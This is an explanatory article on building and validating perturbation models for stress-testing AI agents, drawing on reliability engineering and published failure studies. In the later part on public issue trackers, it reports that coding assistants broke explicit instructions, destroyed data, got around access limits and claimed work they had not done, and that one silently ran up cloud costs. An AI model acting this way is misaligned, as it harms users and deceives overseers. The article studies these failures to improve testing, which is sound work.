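# Perturbation Models for Stress-Testing AI Systems: How to Match Them to Production Conditions and Check the Match

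## What a perturbation model is and what it means for one to match production

In a stress test of an AI system, testers deliberately disturb the system's inputs, tools or surroundings and count how often it fails. Engineers tested ordinary software and hardware this way long before language models. Fault injection means making a component fail deliberately, for example by returning an error in place of a tool's answer, and chaos engineering means doing this to a live service, as Netflix did. Testers have since applied the method to agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools. A stress test is one kind of evaluation, and according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams that lack good evaluations can easily end up catching problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others.

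In engineering, production means real use. *Production conditions* are the users, inputs, tools and infrastructure that a system encounters in production, at their actual frequencies. The result of a stress test applies to production only to the extent that the disturbances in the test resemble those in production, and this resemblance can fail in several separate ways.

An AI customer-service agent for an online shop, for example, reads a customer's message, looks up the shop's policy documents, calls tools to find the order or open a ticket, and answers. Sometimes the customer misspells the product, the order tool does not reply in time, and the document store holds last year's returns policy.

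### Perturbations, severity and rates

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to what the agent reads, its tools or its surroundings, made to test whether the agent still works. An *axis* is one kind of condition that can vary, such as spelling errors, tool timeouts or outdated documents. *Severity* is how strong a perturbation is along its axis, so a message with one swapped letter is less severe than one with many typos. The *injection rate* is the share of test cases or tool calls to which testers apply the perturbation. A *perturbation model* specifies which perturbations occur, how often, how severely and in what combinations. Testers draw perturbed tests from the model to form a *stress suite*.

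*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes such a model in some detail, with customer support as one of its four settings. The model changes the wording of requests at increasing levels of severity. The light level swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions, and the medium level adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections halfway through the task. The medium profile for tools makes 17.5% of calls go wrong. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts, 25% are refusals because of too many requests, 20% are truncated answers, 15% are changed data formats and 15% are stale data. About 4.4% of all tool calls therefore time out, and 2.6% return stale data. These figures are presets, not counts from a live service.

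It matters whether a fault rate is per tool call or per conversation. Gupta's support tasks took 4.8 tool calls on average. If each call has an independent 17.5% chance of going wrong, a conversation with five calls has about a 62% chance of at least one fault. Someone who reads 17.5% as the share of conversations with a fault will think the test is much milder than it is.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

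Sort everything the agent meets in production into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover all cases. Let pᵢ be the share of cases that fall under condition i, and fᵢ the system's failure rate under that condition. The overall failure rate is then

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

or, for short, R = Σ pᵢfᵢ. This is only the law of total probability, and it is standard in software reliability engineering, where the list of shares goes by the name of operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same sum for self-driving cars, with driving scenarios as the conditions. A stress suite has a sum of its own, with its own shares qᵢ in place of the production shares. Often nobody chose those shares. They fell out of how many tests somebody wrote for each condition.

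As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every conversation involves exactly one of three conditions.

| Condition | Share in the suite | Share in production | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | one third | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| Tool timeouts | one third | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Outdated documents | one third | 15% | 10% | 12% |
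| **Overall, suite shares** | | | **14%** | **10%** |
| **Overall, production shares** | | | **4.6%** | **11.7%** |

With equal weights, A fails 14% of the time and B fails 10%, so the shop buys B. With production shares as weights, A's failure rate is 1.6 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.6% and B's is 9.6 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 11.7%, so B fails about two and a half times as often as A in production. All six measured failure rates were correct, and more tests of the same kind would only have made the shop more confident in the wrong choice.

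The shop could have avoided this with rough estimates of the shares. With outdated documents at 15%, B comes out ahead only if timeouts affect more than about 26% of conversations. The shop could probably have ruled that out by looking at the tool logs for an afternoon.

How much the shares matter depends on how unevenly a system fails. If an agent failed equally often under every condition, any weights would give the same overall failure rate. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses models that are now old, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.0% and 84.0%. Raising the harder set's share from 10% to 90% increases GPT-4o's weighted failure rate from about 13% to 41%,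 but Sonnet 4.5's only from about 11% to 15%. Rankings can also be sensitive to the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) reweighted the benchmarks behind a composite ranking of language models and reports that even moderate changes in the weights put a different model on top 19% of the time.

Agents lose much more accuracy under some perturbations than others. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 22 types of perturbation. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on average, tool errors by about 30, and misleading tool names or descriptions by about 40. An average over those three groups could fall almost anywhere in that range, depending on the share of each group in the test.

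The shares are usually the least well-known numbers in the sum. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) give a method for estimating them from a usage log, as intervals that narrow as the log grows, but in their case study they set the shares at 20% and 80% instead of estimating them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues likewise used the sizes of their test sets as a stand-in for real use, and say so.

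### Four kinds of mismatch

Wrong shares are one way for a suite to mislead. To see the others, write gᵢ for the failure rate that the suite measures under its own version of condition i, which may not equal the true fᵢ. The suite's overall rate minus the production rate is then

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)fᵢ + Σ qᵢ(gᵢ − fᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the error from testing conditions in the wrong proportions, and the right-hand sum is the error from test conditions that differ slightly from the ones they represent. In the table above, every gᵢ equals fᵢ, so the whole gap between 14% and 4.6% comes from the proportions.

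A missing axis is the extreme case of wrong proportions, where qᵢ is zero and pᵢ is not. Suppose the customer switches language halfway through 10% of the shop's conversations, no test covers this, and A fails half of them. A's true failure rate is then about 9.1%, twice the forecast, even if the shop has the other shares exactly right relative to one another. Testers can correct wrong shares afterward by reweighting the results, but they can't correct a missing axis this way. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, weighting is no substitute for observations from a region that nobody tested.

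A perturbation can also share a production fault's name but differ from it in form or severity. Zhou and colleagues justify their timeout test partly by citing a default setting in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, that lets an agent hang indefinitely while it waits for a slow tool. In the test itself, the tool promptly returns the message "Tool execution timed out". An agent that recovers from that message may still hang when a tool returns nothing. According to De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, whether an artificial software fault is representative depends on the change itself, its location, the conditions that trigger it, its context and how the resulting failure behaves. Most descriptions of stress suites give only the change.

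Severity belongs here because each fᵢ is an average over everything that counts as condition i. For example, "typos" covers both a doubled letter and a mangled order number. Zhao makes the same point about requests that mean the same thing but look different, and cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This shows that format can have a large effect, but how often it does depends on which formats users send.

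Testers often try conditions one at a time that occur together in production. Suppose the shop's agent uses a saved copy of a document when the live lookup times out. A timeout is harmless if the copy is fresh, and an old copy is harmless while the lookup works, so separate tests of each pass and miss the case where both occur. In the formula, "timeout and old copy" is a condition with its own share and failure rate, and omitting it from a suite sets its share to zero. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies each family of perturbations separately and leaves compound noise to future work. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) gives each type of noise its own rate in simulated traffic and allows several to affect the same input, but it draws them independently. Two faults with rates of 10% and 5% therefore coincide in 0.5% of cases. In production, one overloaded server can cause both, so the true figure could be as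 high as 5%.

### What the suite is for

Whether a mismatch matters depends on what the suite is for. People use it to forecast how often the system will fail, to find the system's weaknesses, and to guard against regressions, which are faults that appear or come back after somebody changes the system.

Forecasting is the most demanding use, because an error in any of the axes, shares, forms, severities or combinations directly affects the result. In Zhao's example, which uses hypothetical numbers, a company will accept a support agent only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper confidence bound of 2.9% does not support acceptance. Margins this thin leave little room for guessed shares. Choosing between two agents can be easier, since the shares need only fall on the correct side of a threshold,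 like the 26% above.

A tester looking for weaknesses can distort the shares as much as they like. Zhou and colleagues inject a tool error into every test of that type, always at the first tool call. No real service fails that often, but the 100% rate is sensible because they wanted to isolate the effect of each error. The list of axes and the form of each perturbation still have to match production, since unrealistic faults reveal unrealistic weaknesses. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) explain that, for ordinary software, a search for bugs is only as good as the tester's assumptions about bugs, while an assessment of reliability needs a test profile that accurately represents use.

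The shares matter again when the team decides what to fix. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which many faults appeared only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A team that fixes faults in the order its stress suite finds them can spend a long time on ones that rarely cause failures.

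Regression tests need the narrowest match of all. Each test has to recreate the circumstances of one known failure closely enough that the failure would return if the fault did, and it has to do so the same way every time. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write a test for it, and that the test stay in the suite permanently. (CI, continuous integration, is the practice of running automatic checks whenever somebody changes the code.) The test works however common the incident was. The suite's pass rate can't be used to forecast how often the system will fail in production, because it counts each past incident once, regardless of frequency.

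One suite can serve more than one purpose if its builders record how they sampled the tests. But the failure rate from a suite built to find weaknesses can mislead people if it is reported as the expected failure rate in production.

### Inputs, results and failures

A builder can compare a perturbation model with production at three levels to check whether they match, and each level requires different records.

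An input-level comparison measures perturbed inputs against real ones, such as artificial typos against typos from the shop's inbox, or injected timeouts against those in the tool logs. It doesn't require running the agent, so it takes little compute. But it doesn't show whether the differences it finds affect the agent, or whether differences it missed do.

At the level of results, the builder runs the agent on both kinds of material and compares how often it fails, or which of two agents does better. Testers of self-driving cars have worked on this for longer because they depend heavily on simulated roads. Zhao and colleagues propose a formal criterion for a simulator, which is that the failure rate estimated from simulated driving should be within a set distance of the rate estimated from real driving, with a set confidence. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) distinguishes between similarity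 in the raw input, in the system's internal features, in its output and in its safety-critical output. For example, if a real scene and a simulated one both lead the system to turn 20 degrees left, they match in output even if the images look different.

Zhao and colleagues warn that equal failure rates can hide different kinds of failure, and data from De Rosa and colleagues show this happening. They planted faults in OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, with one rule-based tool and two language models. On the 37 functions that all three had altered, the numbers of runs with a visible failure were close: 19, 18 and 22. Twenty of those functions belonged to OpenStack's computing service. In these, the rule-based tool's faults caused one crash of the whole service and seven silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something unusable behind. One language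 model's faults caused six crashes and two silent failures, and the other's caused five crashes and four silent failures. For the shop, a crash would mean that the agent goes down, while a silent failure would mean that it tells customers their refund is on its way when it is not.

The remaining level is failures. A test suite's *failure coverage* is the share of recorded production failures that its tests reproduce. This measure depends on somebody having noticed and recorded the failures, and silent ones are the easiest to miss.

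## Finding out what goes wrong in production

The shop can guess each share in the weighted sum, for example that typos affect 80% of its conversations, or it can count the affected conversations. To count them, it has to keep records before any modelling starts, and each kind of record is incomplete.

### The operational profile

An operational profile lists every operation, or task, that a system performs, along with its probability. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a systematic method for developing one. Engineers list the operations, measure how often each occurs, and divide the tests among them in the same proportions. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most used operations will have had the most tests.

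*More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article Musa wrote for testers on StickyMinds, works through an example adapted from an AT&T product that forwards phone calls and faxes. Of the 500 test cases, 17%, or 85, went to processing a fax. In slides by Musa (1999), the same operation has a probability of 15%, which would give it 75 test cases. An error of that size hardly matters, and Musa thought that even a flawed profile was far better than none. He also thought that engineers overestimate how hard the rates are to get. The business side of a company often has usage figures that the engineers don't know about. An earlier release or a similar system may supply some, and a new product has usually needed a business case that included usage estimates.

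The shop could list its operations, such as order tracking, returns and product questions, in an hour, but a perturbation model needs more detail. Within an operation, Musa's testers give equal probability to each kind of input that the software processes differently. At the shop, this rule would test clean and mangled order numbers equally often, however common each is in production. The shop therefore has to count how often the message contains typos, the tool times out or the document is old, and it should also count which of these occur together. It needs separate counts for each operation because a timeout does harm during a refund but may do none during a product question.

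### Traffic samples and tool-call logs

The best source for inputs is a random sample of real conversations, including the ones that customers abandoned. OpenAI samples past conversations to forecast failure rates before a release. If 15% of a sample of 400 involve outdated documents, the true share is probably within 3.5 percentage points of that, which is precise enough for most decisions about weights. But a condition that affects only one conversation in a thousand has a 67% chance of not appearing in the sample.

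A transcript shows what the customer wrote and what the agent answered, but somebody has to judge whether the answer was right. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). Four of the other five had built theirs from material such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

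In many of these systems, an expert approves the agent's actions before they take effect. Recording every proposed action and the expert's decision lets a team calculate how often the agent fails, because each rejection counts as a failure. A team that records only what happens after approval will find very few failures and may conclude that the agent is reliable.

Privacy limits what a team can keep. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. One team's agent handles medical records under a contract that forbids the model provider to train on them. Teams in regulated fields spent months having experts write and label test data because no public data existed. A team can work around this by taking measurements where the data is stored and keeping only the results, such as the language of each message, the number of misspelled words, the age of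 each document, and the status of each tool call. Removing personal details from stored text is more common, but it can also remove evidence of what went wrong. A filter that replaces every order number with a placeholder also hides mistyped order numbers, which are the typos most likely to make the shop's agent fail.

Tool-call logs raise fewer privacy problems, and they show the total number of calls because the software normally logs successes as well as failures. The shop can use them to find how often the order tool times out, how long it takes to respond and at what times of day errors cluster. The logs are much less useful for faults that look like successes. If a lookup promptly fetches last year's returns policy in the right format, the software logs the call as a success.

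Even a timeout can appear in one log and be missing from another. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes long requests to a Microsoft service for which the front end reported a timeout while the server behind it finished the work and logged a success. A perturbation model built from the server's log would have included none of these timeouts, although users experienced all of them.

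### Incident reports

An incident report is an engineering team's own account of when a serious problem began, what caused it and what ended it. Ranganathan and colleagues analysed all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in Microsoft's inference service, the servers that run AI models and return their output. They attributed 94 incidents (60%) to the software that executes the models, 31 to infrastructure such as faulty machines, 25 to wrong model configuration and 6 to operational mistakes. About 40% of the 94 software incidents were timeouts and 29% were cases of exhausted resources.

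These causes, which outsiders rarely see, suggest what to inject. For instance, the shop's suite builder now knows that a badly formed request header can take a model offline during an update, since header errors made up about 81% of the configuration incidents.

The incident percentages can't be used as fault rates in a perturbation model, because an incident is a different unit from a faulty call. One incident may affect ten requests or ten million, depending on how long it lasts and how busy the service is. In April a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve, and in May a quarter took more than about 49. Timeouts make up about 24% of all the incidents and 25% of tool faults in Gupta's presets, but that match is a coincidence. To turn incidents into an injection rate, the shop would need to know how many calls went wrong in each one.

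Ranganathan and colleagues also left out the lower severity levels, so the data lack brief or mild faults, which an agent may meet every day. When an incident had several causes, they used only the one that came first in the written summary, so the counts omit combinations of causes. Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the 156 incidents before a customer reported them. The other 41 were found another way, and the researchers identify services with little traffic as one place where monitoring fails. Microsoft's confidentiality rules keep the raw records private, so nobody outside the company can recount them differently.

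### Complaints and silent failures

User complaints reveal some failures that aren't logged as errors, such as a wrong answer in a friendly tone. But users complain only when they notice a failure and care enough to write.

This can be put into the notation of the weighted sum. Let vᵢ be the chance that somebody reports a failure that occurs under condition i. The share of reports that concern condition i is then

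sᵢ = pᵢfᵢvᵢ / Σ pⱼfⱼvⱼ

The number of complaints about a condition therefore depends on how common the condition is, how often the agent fails under it, and how often people report the failure. The next table adds invented reporting rates to the earlier example of agent A.

| Condition | Share of conversations | Share of failures | Chance of a report | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 80% | 35% | 5% | 9% |
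| Tool timeouts | 5% | 33% | 50% | 87% |
| Outdated documents | 15% | 33% | 2% | 3% |

Customers report timeouts because they can see them, but few report an outdated returns policy, because they don't know it is outdated. If the shop weighted each fault by its share of customer reports, A would appear to fail 27% of the time and B 7%, and the shop would buy the wrong agent again.

Silent failures are common in ordinary software. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) inspected 567 bug reports on three Eclipse plugins, OpenOffice and the content manager Nuxeo, and studied 119 of them in detail. They judged that 70% of the 119 came from faults that would have been very hard to find in testing before release, most often because there were too many combinations of inputs and settings to try. Of these 83 failures, 44 (53%) were silent, meaning the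 program kept running and a user without special knowledge would have noticed nothing wrong. Another 25 were crashes, and 14 produced an error message. The silent share among all failures is presumably higher, since the study only covers failures that someone noticed and reported.

An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. It chose a database costing $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. Until then, the task would have appeared as completed in every log.

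Checking some of the conversations that look fine can reveal failures that would otherwise be missed. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues have a language model score its confidence in each output, then send experts the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets them estimate how many failures go unnoticed, which they couldn't do by reviewing only flagged outputs. For some tasks, even an expert can't tell right away whether an output is correct. An AI insurance agent's mistakes may become apparent only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

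### Public issue trackers

A team without its own production records can use other people's. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users and developers report problems as *issues* and propose fixes as *pull requests*, and most of these posts are public.

The most thorough comparison of this source with published research is Li, Bahsoon and Chen's *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026). It uses 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. The GitHub search returned about 7,000 hits, or 5,313 distinct issues and pull requests. Text filters and manual cleaning left 995, of which 467 contained at least one usable failure. A language model that had not seen the classification scheme split these into single faults, and people checked the splits. The resulting GitHub records come from 229 projects, none of which supplied more than 8.9% of them.

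Each record got four labels: whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible; one of 65 types of failure; the stage of the work at which the failure arose; and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. One person did the main labelling, with a language model as a second reviewer. Another person then labelled 150 of the GitHub records and 80 of the literature records without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.61 and 0.79. That is decent for judgments of this kind, but a fair number of labels could still be disputed, so differences of a point or two between types mean little.

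The differences between the two sources are much larger than that.

| Failure | Share of literature records | Share of GitHub records |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input has the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |

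A perturbation model built from GitHub would give failing tools about nine times the weight that one built from research papers would. Li and colleagues tested whether a few busy projects could explain such gaps. The 46.6-point gap in the last row barely changed when they dropped the ten largest projects, or when they kept only the 22 papers that study language-model agents empirically. Its 95% interval is 39.1 to 53.6 points, allowing for similarity among records from the same paper or project.

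The gap between the two collections of records is real, but Li and colleagues warn repeatedly that it reflects what each source makes visible and need not reflect how common the failures are in real use. Their data can't distinguish a failure that nobody reported from one that never happened. The pattern may be because a developer whose tool call fails has an error message to paste into an issue, while a developer whose agent planned badly has a mediocre result and may simply try again. Researchers who read an agent's steps one by one are better placed to see the bad plan. In the notation above, vᵢ differs between the sources, and neither source gives pᵢ.

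The list of types is still useful for finding missing axes. When Li and colleagues applied it to 69 failures from 12 later studies, 68 fitted an existing type. But a builder using the list has to separate conditions from results. Among the 771 GitHub failures in the largest cluster, where an agent was acting on its surroundings mid-task, 61% had causes outside the agent, which testers can inject. The other 39% were the agent's own errors, such as calling a tool with a made-up argument, and a suite should try to provoke and count these.

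Combinations of faults are harder to recover from the dataset. Only ten GitHub records carry the label for joint responsibility, which is unsurprising because the procedure split every report into single faults. Of the 467 issues and pull requests, 301 produced more than one record, and a builder would have to go back to those 301 to find out which faults occur together.

Studies of GitHub also disagree about which failures are most common, mostly because they have different rules for what to include. Al Hasan and Biswas started from 16,586 issues in the repositories of 13 code models and coding assistants. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. One failure could fall into several categories. In 40.4% the assistant broke an explicit instruction, in 24.5% it destroyed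 data, code or system files, in 18.3% it got around access limits, and in 15.7% it claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. Failures of outside tools, the largest category in the data of Li and colleagues, rank much lower here, but Al Hasan and Biswas had excluded six agent frameworks whose trackers consisted mainly of interface bugs, local setup errors and problems with outside services. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers people who run open models on their own machines, and 61.1% of its 705 confirmed failures were crashes.

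Failure reports also overrepresent severe failures, because people are more likely to write up a deleted codebase than a clumsy variable name. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of their 547 reported failures, about 60%, as high or critical in severity, but that share would be a poor guide to how severe a typical failure is.

### Counts need a denominator

More than 65% of the failures in the coding study arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. Bug fixing may account for many of them simply because it is what people use coding assistants for most. The study collected only confirmed failures and no successful runs, so its data can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any task. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations, though in places they write as if bug fixing and setup and configuration were the riskiest tasks.

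Failure counts can mislead when they aren't adjusted for how much each model is used. Yu and colleagues confirmed 449 failures for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and 86 for DeepSeek's. Qwen's repositories had 45,700 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and DeepSeek's had 223,200, so Qwen had about 25 times as many failures per star. That ratio is unreliable too, because stars don't measure use. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference in counts to factors such as community size, release dates and popularity. A fair comparison would require the number of times people ran each model, which isn't publicly available.

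Musa proposed counting failures per *natural unit*, a unit of work meaningful to the customer, such as a phone call, a transaction or a printed page. For the shop, that is probably a conversation, with tool calls as a second unit for tool faults. It is important to log every unit, including the uneventful ones.

A denominator also gives meaning to a count of zero. Suppose the shop has logged n conversations without a single wrongly issued refund. If each conversation independently has a chance p of such a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

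(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, seeing no failures in 10,000 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%. A shop that handles a million conversations a year could therefore wrongly issue up to about 300 refunds in that time.

The rule can give the shop too low a limit for several reasons. It assumes that somebody would have noticed each failure. If the shop notices only one in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 0.3%. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 10,000 came from 200 business customers, and each customer's setup either triggers the failure every time or never does, the shop has in effect 200 observations, and up to 1.5% of such customers could be affected. Finally, the limit applies to the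 mixture of conditions in the log, not to each condition separately. If timeouts affected 5% of the conversations, only 500 of them provide evidence about refunds during a timeout, so the limit for that condition is 0.6%.

The same calculation works for conditions that never appear in the sample. If nobody switches language in a sample of 400 conversations, up to about 0.75% of all conversations may still involve a switch. The shop can work out whether 0.75% would matter, so this figure is a better basis for leaving an axis out of the suite than "we have never seen it".

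### Traffic changes while the records accumulate

Finding rare failures takes a long record, but a long record mixes old conditions with new ones. A shop with 1,000 conversations a week needs ten weeks to collect 10,000, and by then it may have changed its model, its documents or its order tool. Ranganathan and colleagues limited their counts to three months partly for this reason, but their system still changed during that time. Its text output grew by a factor of about 1.27 between April and June, so a constant number of incidents would have meant about a fifth fewer per unit of text.

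Fault rates can change much faster than traffic. For one customer of the same service, the share of requests ending in one timeout error fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed how the system handled long requests. An injection rate taken from February's log would have been almost six times the actual rate in March.

Public records of failures also change over time. In the data of Al Hasan and Biswas, cases of an assistant losing track of earlier context peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to 7 by December. The count alone could reflect less reporting, but the number of category labels for all failures rose from 99 in October to 179 in December, so the share for lost context fell from about 16% to 4%. Models that can take in longer texts may explain the drop, but Al Hasan and Biswas could not confirm this because the issues don't consistently record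 the model version. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), who collected 1,268 agent bugs from public forums and GitHub for *When Agents Fail*, note that developers now tend to take their problems to AI assistants instead, which leaves fewer and poorer public posts. A falling number of reports may therefore mean only that people have stopped posting.

The shop can avoid the missing-version problem in its own logs with almost no effort by storing the date, the model version and the versions of the tools and documents with every conversation. It should also store what the tools returned. Gazzola and colleagues found that 54 of the 70 failures whose steps they could count took at most three user actions to trigger, once the program and its environment were in the right state. For the shop's agent, that state includes the old policy document or the late reply from the order tool, neither of which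 appears in the customer's messages.

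## Building the perturbation model: types, rates, severity and combinations

The shop now has a list of things that go wrong and rough counts for some of them. To turn these into tests, it has to choose which perturbations to include, how often, how severely and at what point in a task to apply each, and which to combine. *ProFIPy* (Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues, 2020), which presents a tool for injecting faults into Python programs, divides the job into what to inject, when and where. Builders of agent benchmarks have so far worked much harder on what to inject than on the rest.

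### Types: a taxonomy or field records

A builder can ask what could go wrong in each part of the system, or read the records of what did go wrong.

In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues treat an agent's work as a loop with four places where noise can enter: the text the agent reads, the list of tools it picks from, the names and descriptions it relies on to tell which tool is cheaper or faster, and the result it gets back. They spread their 22 types of noise across all four. Checking each place in turn is a good way to find missing tests. A shop that had thought only of typos and timeouts would notice that it had no test for the tool list, where a new supplier might add a second tool with the same name as the order tool.

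A taxonomy doesn't give frequencies, and nobody can show that it is complete. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, gives the example of an IEEE standard for classifying software defects. The 1994 version listed defect types in detail, but many applied to only one kind of technology, and the 2010 revision left the list out.

The best example of working from records comes from software fault injection, in which testers plant bugs in a program to see whether the surrounding system tolerates them. In *Emulation of Software Faults* (2006), João Durães and Henrique Madeira based such bugs on 668 real faults from 12 open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel. Each fault had been discovered after release, and its patch showed what the code should have contained. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Durães, Fonseca and colleagues,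 summarises the method.

Durães and Madeira sorted the faults by the change that repaired them, using an existing scheme with classes such as wrong assignments, missing checks and flawed algorithms. Within each class they noted whether a piece of code was missing (64% of all faults), wrong (33%) or unnecessary (3%). They then described that piece and the code around it precisely enough for a program to recreate the fault, for example as a "missing call to a function" rather than an "algorithm fault".

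To be worth injecting, a fault type had to occur at least as often as the average type and in more than two of the programs. Eighteen types passed, and together they account for 68% of the faults. They led to 13 *fault operators*, each with a pattern that finds suitable places in a program, a change to make there, and constraints. The operator for a missing function call finds a call and deletes it, but only if the program ignores the call's result and the call is not the only statement in its block. According to Natella, the constraints are meant to make the injected faults more like those that occurred in the field.

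The shop can write its own operators. Suppose several transcripts show the agent quoting a returns policy that had just changed. An operator for this problem has to be more specific than "stale data". It could find a task that depends on the returns policy and replace the current policy with the previous version, but only if the two versions give different answers for that customer.

Field records can also miss some types of fault. The patches contained no information about timing, so Durães and Madeira had to leave out faults in which two processes interfere with each other. The share of each fault type also differs between programs. In their data, algorithm faults made up 45% of the faults in the text editor Vim but 15% in Joe, another text editor. The share across the whole sample was 40%, close to the 43% in data that Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) had gathered from a large IBM operating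 system, and Durães and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the distribution holds for programs in general.

Using fault frequencies from another system can change a result considerably. Natella describes an experiment in which Ng and Chen injected faults into an operating system and measured how often the resulting crashes corrupted data on disk. The corruption rate was 0.18% when they weighted the fault types by their frequency in IBM's MVS system, and 1.25% when they used weights from a Tandem system. Synchronisation faults had a weight of 63.5% in the MVS set and none in the Tandem set. Both estimates are rough and their intervals overlap, but a sevenfold difference is large enough to make borrowed frequencies risky.

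Cotroneo and colleagues therefore let users adapt the operators to their own system. For OpenStack they restricted the missing-call operator to functions whose names begin with "delete", because developers had forgotten such calls before. They also suggest leaving out faults that a company's own checks already prevent.

Records can also help testers decide where to inject faults. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) used the wording of bug reports to find the relevant code and injected common kinds of bug there. Even with 100 injected faults for each of 157 real ones, it produced a fault *coupled* to the real one in only 36% of cases, which means that only tests that catch the real fault catch the injected one. Conventional injection at random places did so in less than 1% of cases.

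I expect most teams will do best by taking perturbation types from their own records, then checking a taxonomy for any the records missed.

### What a bug report establishes

Evidence that a fault exists is much easier to get than evidence about how it behaves. The table lists four grades of evidence, using the shop's order tool as the example.

| What the evidence establishes | Example | What the shop needs |
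|---|---|---|
| That the fault exists | The tool has timed out at least once | One bug report |
| How often it occurs | 2% of first attempts time out | A log that counts all calls |
| What form it takes | The agent waits 60 seconds and receives nothing | A record of what reached the agent, and when |
| What it occurs with | Most timeouts happen during sales, when other tools are slow too | Logs matched by conversation and time |

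Zhou and colleagues took unusual care to show that their 22 perturbation types occur in practice, though this evidence doesn't establish how often. They linked each type to a GitHub issue or a published study, then reread every issue to check that it matched. They replaced two that didn't, including one cited for reworded tool descriptions that actually described a bug in a scoring program. They also name four types for which no single issue matches the test exactly.

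The fault in a test often differs in form from the fault in the issue behind it. The typo tests are based on an issue in which an agent copied a misspelt technical name into the name of a tool, which crashed the program. Yet the instructions for generating the benchmark's typos forbid any change to technical terms, proper nouns or numbers, which rules out the kind of typo that caused the crash. In the issue behind the duplicate-name tests, the software froze, but the five tests based on it measure which tool the agent chooses. The issue behind the authorisation test describes a silent failure, but in the test there is an error message.

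Sometimes the testing tool limits which faults can be reproduced. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* reports that Xception, a tool for injecting faults into running programs, could not emulate about 44% of a set of real software faults. Similarly, a test harness that can only replace the answer from an agent's tool with a line of text can't make the agent wait.

### Rates in ReliabilityBench

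ReliabilityBench treats the amount of trouble as a setting that the tester can vary. Gupta defines a reliability surface, which in simplified notation is

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of P(all k runs succeed | rewording at level ε, tool faults at level λ)

Here k is the number of times the agent attempts the same task. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Without injected faults, one agent succeeded in 91.7% of its runs on customer-support tasks, but when it attempted a task twice, it succeeded both times in only 83.3% of cases.

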